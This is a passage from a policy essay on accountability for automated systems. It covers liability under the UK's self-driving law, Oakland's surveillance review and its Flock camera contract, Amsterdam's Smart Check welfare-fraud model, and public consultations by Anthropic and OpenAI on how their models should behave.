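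If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems. The operator and the self-driving company can be the same firm. Under these rules, the self-driving company would be responsible if its software made a car pull over with a pedestrian underneath, as happened in San Francisco. The regulator could not penalise the self-driving company for an infraction caused entirely by an operator's breach of its own duties.

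The Act may leave some families dissatisfied. If an approved car kills someone, there may be no driver to prosecute, and the company could face only a fine. The government still has to set the maximum. Prosecutors could try to charge the company with corporate manslaughter, but they would have to show a gross failure in how senior managers ran it.

### The driver in London

London's first robotaxis do not yet work this way. Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026, with a driver ready to intervene (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets as Europe weighs more*, 2026). The cars have ordinary private hire licences, so the driver stays legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software is driving (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026).

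That driver is in much the same legal position as Vasquez. The Act's protection would not help even if it were in force, because it covers only cars that are safe with nobody watching the road. Test cars are not yet safe enough for that, so their drivers will keep carrying this risk unless regulators also hold the company to its own duties, such as limiting shifts and checking that drivers are alert.

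Britain is introducing the Act in stages:

| Part of the Act | Status |
|---|---|
| Permits for driverless passenger services | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Limits on advertising a car as "self-driving" | In force from 7 January 2027 |
| Safety standard for approving cars | Consultation ran from June to September 2026 |
| Self-driving company, protection for users, licensed operators | Expected from late 2027 |

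*Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) is the source for the first three rows, and *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads Operating Under the Self-Driving Pilot Scheme* (Jones Day, 2026) gives the date for the rest. The government brought the permits forward so that companies could run pilots before the full system was ready.

The consultation settled that permits can last up to five years and that safety drivers in the pilots must hold a taxi or private hire licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*. For a taxi-like service, the local licensing authority must also agree. Digital Policy Alert notes that the power to impose civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules has not yet taken effect, which is an odd gap in a scheme meant to hold companies to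 account. By early September, no operator had completed the first stage of the permit process in London.

The safety standard is less settled. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government proposes that a self-driving car should be as safe as a careful and competent human driver. That is safer than the average driver, who is sometimes tired, distracted or drunk. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard too low. The government argues that nobody has defined a higher one and that demanding it would delay cars that could save lives.

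Both sides have a point. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, reports 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. If other companies can match that, the proposed standard may soon look lenient. The government could start with that standard and raise it as the cars improve, because the Act allows ministers to revise it and gives Parliament 40 days to reject the change.

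### Who was driving?

A car that still needs a human for part of the journey has to hand over control. The Act calls its warning a transition demand, and gives the user a set period to take over. The length of this period is still undecided, but a United Nations rule for automated lane-keeping requires at least ten seconds. Using that figure, responsibility for a motorway crash would fall as follows:

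| When the crash happens | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|
| The car is driving itself and has given no warning | The company |
| Six seconds after the warning | The company |
| Twelve seconds after the warning, and the user has not taken over | The user |
| The same, but the car reacted dangerously to the missed handover | The company |
| Just after the user took over, because of something the car did earlier | The company, if the user then drove as well as a careful driver could |

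The user has to prove that the car was driving itself and, in most cases, that her time to take over had not run out, so an error of a second or two in the car's clock could decide whether she has a defence. She would need the car's records to prove this, but the company would probably hold them, and might face a fine if they showed that the car was driving.

The Act gives the user some help by requiring each approval to specify how the driver switches the system on and off, and by letting the government require companies to share data with public authorities and insurers. The government should also require that the car send a time-stamped record to somewhere the company cannot alter it. Otherwise the user could become a moral crumple zone again, taking the blame whenever the records were missing.

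### Several suppliers, one name

Naming one company is most useful when the fault lies between two products. In Tempe, Volvo's emergency braking worked and Uber's software worked as designed, but Uber had switched off the emergency braking without fully replacing it. An investigator might have spent months deciding whose product was defective. Under the British system, the regulator could deal with the named company at once, and that company could recover its losses from a supplier under their contract. Meanwhile, injured people can claim from the car's insurer, as CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains.

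But the named company may know little about a supplier's software, and a small manufacturer could struggle to get that information from a large developer. Some respondents to the call for evidence on safety principles wanted the principles to cover the supply chain too, but the government prefers to deal with most such issues in other parts of the system. It has also asked which software changes should need a new approval, but has not yet decided. It could use the FDA's change plans for medical devices as a model.

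The company also has to stay in business for as long as people use its cars. The government suggests that the company might prove its financial strength with an overdraft or insurance instead of cash. This helps start-ups enter the market, but a bank may withdraw an overdraft just when a company gets into trouble. If the company collapsed and nobody took over its role, the regulator could suspend the approval. Owners would then have to drive the cars themselves, and a car without a steering wheel would be useless. The government could reduce this risk by requiring the company to arrange a successor or set aside money for updates.

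### Telling the regulator the truth

The system also depends on honest reporting, because the company knows far more than the regulator about what its cars have done. The Act makes it a crime to give the regulator false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information that the regulator requires. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that the missing information would have shown to be a risk.

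A company cannot go to prison, so the rules can require it to nominate a person responsible for the information it provides, much as British banks name senior managers. If the company commits the basic offence, that person does too, unless they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. A senior manager who agreed to the deception is also guilty.

Cruise's omission might have been an offence under such a law if the rules required it to report what the car did after the impact. The 14-year maximum would not have applied, because the pedestrian had already been injured. It could have applied if Cruise had known beforehand that its cars might drag someone and had concealed this from the regulator.

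Heavy penalties could make engineers afraid to talk after a crash. To address this, the Act generally bars prosecutors from using a person's answers to the regulator against them, except in cases about offences such as lying or withholding information. It also provides for separate inspectors, who will investigate crashes to find the cause without assigning blame, as the NTSB does.

Uber had video of its safety drivers but seldom watched it, so even under such a law it would have had few lapses to report. The Act lets the government require companies to collect information as well as share it. The new rules should therefore list the events an approved car must record, such as emergency stops and missed handovers, and require the company to review them.

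## Surveillance and welfare systems: affected people take part in the decision

Elaine Herzberg had no say in whether Uber tested its cars on Tempe's streets. Some cities now involve residents before an agency starts using a system on them. Oakland, California, reviews surveillance equipment in public before the police can buy it, and Amsterdam consulted welfare clients about a model that would select their applications for investigation. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked members of the public how their models should behave, but neither these participants nor the residents and welfare clients had the power to stop a system.

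### Four powers

People affected by a system can have a right to be informed about it, to be consulted, to refuse it, or to get a remedy when it harms them. A hospital informs its patients about an X-ray tool by publishing the tool's error rate, and consults them by asking a patients' panel about the purchase. Patients can refuse the tool if the panel has a veto, or if each patient can insist on a radiologist working without it. They have a remedy if they can get a wrong decision reversed or win compensation for a missed tumour.

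A hospital that informs and consults patients can still do what it planned, so neither step makes it accountable to them. Letting patients refuse or obtain a remedy brings the hospital closer to being accountable, because both have consequences for it.

| Who | Informed | Consulted | Could refuse | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland residents | Yes | Yes, through a commission and public meetings | No, the city council decides | Yes, they can sue |
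| Amsterdam welfare clients | Yes | Yes, through an advisory council | No, a city official decided | Partly, they could contest a decision on their benefits |
| Anthropic's participants, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's participants, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The law often doesn't require that affected people take part in the decision. A deployer can complete the EU's fundamental rights assessment, for example, without consulting anyone the system will affect.

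### How Oakland reviews surveillance

According to GovTech, Oakland created its Privacy Advisory Commission after residents learned that a surveillance project meant for the port and airport was spreading to the rest of the city. The city council passed a surveillance ordinance in May 2018, and more than 20 other American cities and counties have similar laws.

If the police want cameras that read number plates, they must first write an impact report describing the technology, its cost and its likely effect on civil liberties. They must also write a use policy setting out who may use the cameras and for what, how long the police keep the data and who else may see it. The commission discusses both documents at a public meeting and makes a recommendation. Before the police can go ahead, the council must consider that recommendation and decide whether the benefits outweigh the costs. The police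 must repeat these steps to use the cameras in a new way.

The mayor and council members nominate volunteers for the commission's nine seats. Individuals can also ask a court to enforce the ordinance, according to a summary of the draft by the City of Oakland (2017).

Every year the police must report on each technology they use. The commission then tells the council that the benefits still outweigh the costs, that the police should stop using the technology, or that the policy needs changes. On the commission's recommendation, the City of Oakland (2021) amended the rules to require that the reports cover data sharing with outside bodies and the race of people the equipment may have identified.

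The reports can arrive too late to be of much use. The police report on ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that detects gunfire, covered 2024 but was dated August 2025, and it was still in the City of Oakland's *Privacy Advisory Commission meeting agenda packet* (2026) for February. A problem from January 2024 could have been two years old before the commission discussed it. The commission reviewed the 2025 report on the plate readers sooner, in June 2026.

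### The Flock contract

In 2025 the Oakland police wanted a new contract with Flock Safety, whose 290 cameras read number plates on the city's roads. A resident wrote in *OPD surveillance technology*, a collection of letters to the council, that the cameras scanned more than 638 million plates that year. That would be about 6,000 per camera per day.

The commission voted 4–2 against the proposal in October. It worried about who else might get the data and had doubts about the vendor, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). Residents feared that federal immigration agents would use the cameras to find people, even though Oakland, as a sanctuary city, limits its help to those agents. The police replied that they had blocked agencies outside California from their Flock data.

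On 18 November the council's Public Safety Committee split 2–2 and did not send the contract to a final vote. The council had seemed ready to ignore the commission, according to Briefly's *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company*, but hundreds of people rallied against the deal. Together, the commission's advice and the protest stopped the purchase, at least for the moment.

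The council's Rules Committee then fast-tracked the contract to the full council, which approved a two-year, $2m version by 7 votes to 1 in December. Carroll Fife cast the only vote against, as Hoodline's *Oakland City Council Approves $2M Contract with Flock Safety Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025) reports. Rowena Brown, who had also opposed it in committee, must have changed sides.

But the approved version had new conditions, according to Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network*. The police may not share data with immigration authorities, or with other states investigating abortions or gender-affirming care. New data sharing needs two approvals, independent auditors must check the system every quarter, and the city must invite competing bids within 18 months. The contract also allows up to 40 cameras that can turn and zoom, and lets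 the police connect private cameras to Flock's system.

The commission therefore lost the vote, but it probably helped to secure the conditions, which closely match its objections. How much these conditions protect people depends on the audits, because a police force elsewhere in California with access to Oakland's data could still search it for a federal agency, and only someone who checks the search records would notice.

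The dispute also damaged the commission. Two members resigned the week before the committee vote, and one of them, former chair Brian Hofer, sued the city over how the police handled the data, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025). Only five members voted at the June 2026 meeting, according to the minutes in the City of Oakland's *Privacy Advisory Commission agenda* (2026). By July residents were writing to the council again to oppose a police request to search the plate data for more reasons.

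A stronger ordinance could let the commission's refusal stand unless two-thirds of the council overruled it and gave written reasons. The Flock contract would still have passed, with 7 votes out of 8, but the council would have had to answer the commission's objections one by one.

### Amsterdam builds a careful model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. The city knew that earlier Dutch systems had gone badly wrong, especially a national algorithm used to detect childcare benefits fraud, which contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents. The fullest account of the project is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

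When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced, and payments can be late while they investigate. They find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. Smart Check was supposed to take over the first screening. It gave each application a risk score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and sent applications scoring above 0.56 to the investigators. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and save €2.4m a year.

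The city took more precautions than most. It chose a model that lets staff see how each fact affects the score. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. It assessed the risks to privacy and human rights, and tested the model for bias. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project.

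The Participation Council's 15 members include welfare recipients and people who speak for them. City staff first showed them the plan in the autumn of 2021, and the council's comments led the city to use fewer facts about each applicant and to leave out age. But in March 2022, after two more meetings, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate.

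Even a fairly accurate model can flag mostly innocent people when fraud is rare, which supports their argument. Of 1,000 applications, 30 would be fraudulent. A model that caught 24 of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would also flag about 49 honest people for investigation, about two for every fraud it caught. These error rates are invented, and the city was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud.

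### The bias moves

The city went ahead and tested the model on past applications in May 2022. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants it flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
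| Applicants it flagged wrongly, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Foreigners fared worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted needless investigations to burden the groups equally.

No correction could have made the groups equal on every measure. The share of applicants wrongly flagged is the share flagged multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong (34.6% × 39.6% = 13.7% for Dutch applicants). If two groups have the same share of applicants wrongly flagged and the same share of flags that are wrong, the model must flag both groups at the same rate, even if one group makes more mistakes on its forms. It would then miss more of that group's mistakes. Choosing between these measures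 means deciding who should bear which error, so the choice is as much political as technical.

To correct the bias, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to cases where an applicant with a Western nationality had deserved investigation or an applicant with a non-Western nationality had not, and less weight to the rest. The new version looked much fairer on nationality, so the city tried it on real applications between June and August 2023.

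| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, on past applications | About equal | Men, much as before |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

In the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, the bias had reversed. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at choosing them. This was partly because more than half the cases in its training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of welfare clients. A higher cut-off score would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the change in bias harder to explain. A correction that works on one year's applicants may not work on the next year's.

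### Who could stop Smart Check

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, had the power to stop the pilot and did so in late November 2023. Project staff wanted about another year to improve the model. Groot Wassink later told the elected city council that he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

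This is accountability in Bovens's sense, because Groot Wassink expected to have to defend the pilot to people who could hurt him politically, and he acted before they did. However, the city council had little influence over the launch because staff told it about the project only in March 2023, after years of work.

The Participation Council had asked for the same decision 20 months earlier. A veto would have spared 1,600 applicants the pilot and saved some of the roughly €535,000 the city spent, but the city would not have learned how the corrected model performed on real applications.

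Applicants had a partial remedy. Dutch law lets people object to a decision about their benefits and then appeal to a court, but an investigation is not a refusal of benefits. Someone the model flagged by mistake might get her money weeks late and have nothing to appeal against. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal increased trust in AI only slightly. The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups in designing the AI instead.

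Stopping the model did not make the process fair. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. The city promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said its members had always called the old process discriminatory.

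### Asking the public to write a model's rules

Developers of general-purpose models have tried to consult a much wider public. In October 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, had about 1,000 Americans help choose rules for a chatbot. The sample roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on proposed rules or added their own, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

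Four researchers from the two organisations turned the votes into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on this list with one trained on Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories and did about as well on language and mathematics. But the exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. The company used one principle from it, on respect for disabled people, for its Claude 3 models in 2024.

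OpenAI did something similar in *Collective alignment* (2025) with its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreed mostly about political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience.

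That 80% depends partly on the model that did the ranking. OpenAI concedes that a different model might interpret the document differently, and that the one it used had already learned from data on human preferences. If the company counted agreement on each pair of answers, two people ranking at random would agree 50% of the time.

OpenAI kept the final decision, and the results show how it used it:

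| What participants favoured | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content | Adopted it for content aimed at a broad audience |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Rejected it, citing the risk of mass targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed it for more research |

This summary of the outcome comes from LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also includes the political rule and still restricts erotica. OpenAI's September release notes mention several other improvements based on the same public input.

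OpenAI had good reason to reject tailored political messages, since a participant who likes one such message has not considered the effect of a campaign sending ten million of them. But the company never took its final proposals back to the participants, so they could not say whether it had understood them or respond to its reasons. Participants could influence what a chatbot would say about politics, but neither company asked them whether it should release a model at all, such as one that is good at hacking.

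### What affected people notice

Affected people have the most to lose from a bad system, and unlike the developer, they earn nothing from its sale. They also know about harms that do not appear in test results. A welfare client in Amsterdam, for example, could explain what a late payment does to someone with no savings, which a data scientist could not learn by measuring how often Smart Check flagged the wrong person.

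When everyone else is checking a system's design, affected people may also question its purpose, which a bias test does not examine. Amsterdam's official reviewers examined whether the city had built Smart Check responsibly, while the Participation Council asked whether the city should subject applicants to it at all. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

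The pilot's failure supports the Participation Council's warning, but one correct warning is limited evidence of good judgement. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would have accepted any version. If he is right, its objection was weak evidence of faults in this model. It was still useful as a statement that the people concerned did not want the system, which the city needed to know before spending half a million euros on it.

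### Access, time and blame

Community panels rarely get to examine the system. The Participation Council saw presentations, while journalists later obtained the model's code through a public records request and tested it for eight months. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from handing over applicants' records, so the city ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and sent them the totals. A panel could have an expert it chose test a system in the same way, but it would have to trust the city to run the tests honestly.

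A panel may also fail to represent the people it speaks for. In Oakland, an undocumented immigrant may fear the plate readers, while a neighbour whose car has been stolen twice may want more of them. A commission of nine cannot speak for everyone affected. Giving the commission a veto would also let its unelected members overrule a council that voters can remove. This is a better argument for making the council give reasons than for letting it ignore the commission.

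*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a related objection to Anthropic's experiment, that principles chosen by most participants would govern everyone else. The sample size makes this worse for small minorities. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but it would include only about ten people from a group that makes up 1% of the population. The margin of error for those ten would be about 31 points, so the survey would provide almost no reliable information about what the group wanted. Organisers can address this by recruiting extra people from groups that face particular risks and reporting their answers separately.

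Oakland's commissioners read long technical reports without pay, which favours people with spare evenings and professional knowledge. A single parent on welfare or a man with two jobs is much less likely to volunteer. Cities pay consultants to review such systems and could pay panel members too, preferably from a budget that the agency under review does not control.

Taking part can even leave people worse off. If the Participation Council had approved Smart Check, the city could have answered later complaints by saying that welfare clients had agreed to it. The council would have shared the blame without having the power to prevent the harm, much like the safety driver in Tempe. It avoided this by ending its involvement and putting its objection in writing. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed seem to have drawn the same distinction, rating affected people among the most vulnerable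 to AI risks but giving them little responsibility for addressing those risks.

### Speaking for the whole world

The people affected by a frontier model are much harder to identify than the X-ray tool's patients or Smart Check's applicants. A model that can hack may harm people who have never used it, in countries where its developer has no office.

A global survey is one way to hear from affected people. OpenAI's is a start, but all participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. Even a perfectly representative survey would be better for learning what people prefer than for deciding whether a developer's safety tests are good enough, which takes time and access to evidence.

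Governments have a stronger claim to speak for their citizens, at least where people can vote them out, but few governments have any influence over the leading developers. When the United States restricted Fable 5, British hospitals lost access, and British voters had no say in the decision. They would also have had no say if the United States had allowed a dangerous model to be released.

Existing organisations could fill part of the gap. Patients' groups, trade unions, disability organisations and the maintainers of widely used software already speak for people who face particular risks, and they can hire experts. A regulator could show them the test results that concern their members, in confidence where necessary, and require the developer to answer their objections in writing before a release. These groups would still be unelected, and those from rich countries would probably dominate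 unless someone paid for others to take part. The regulator would also need the power to delay the release if the developer's answers were poor. Otherwise, the groups would be in the same position as Amsterdam's Participation Council.
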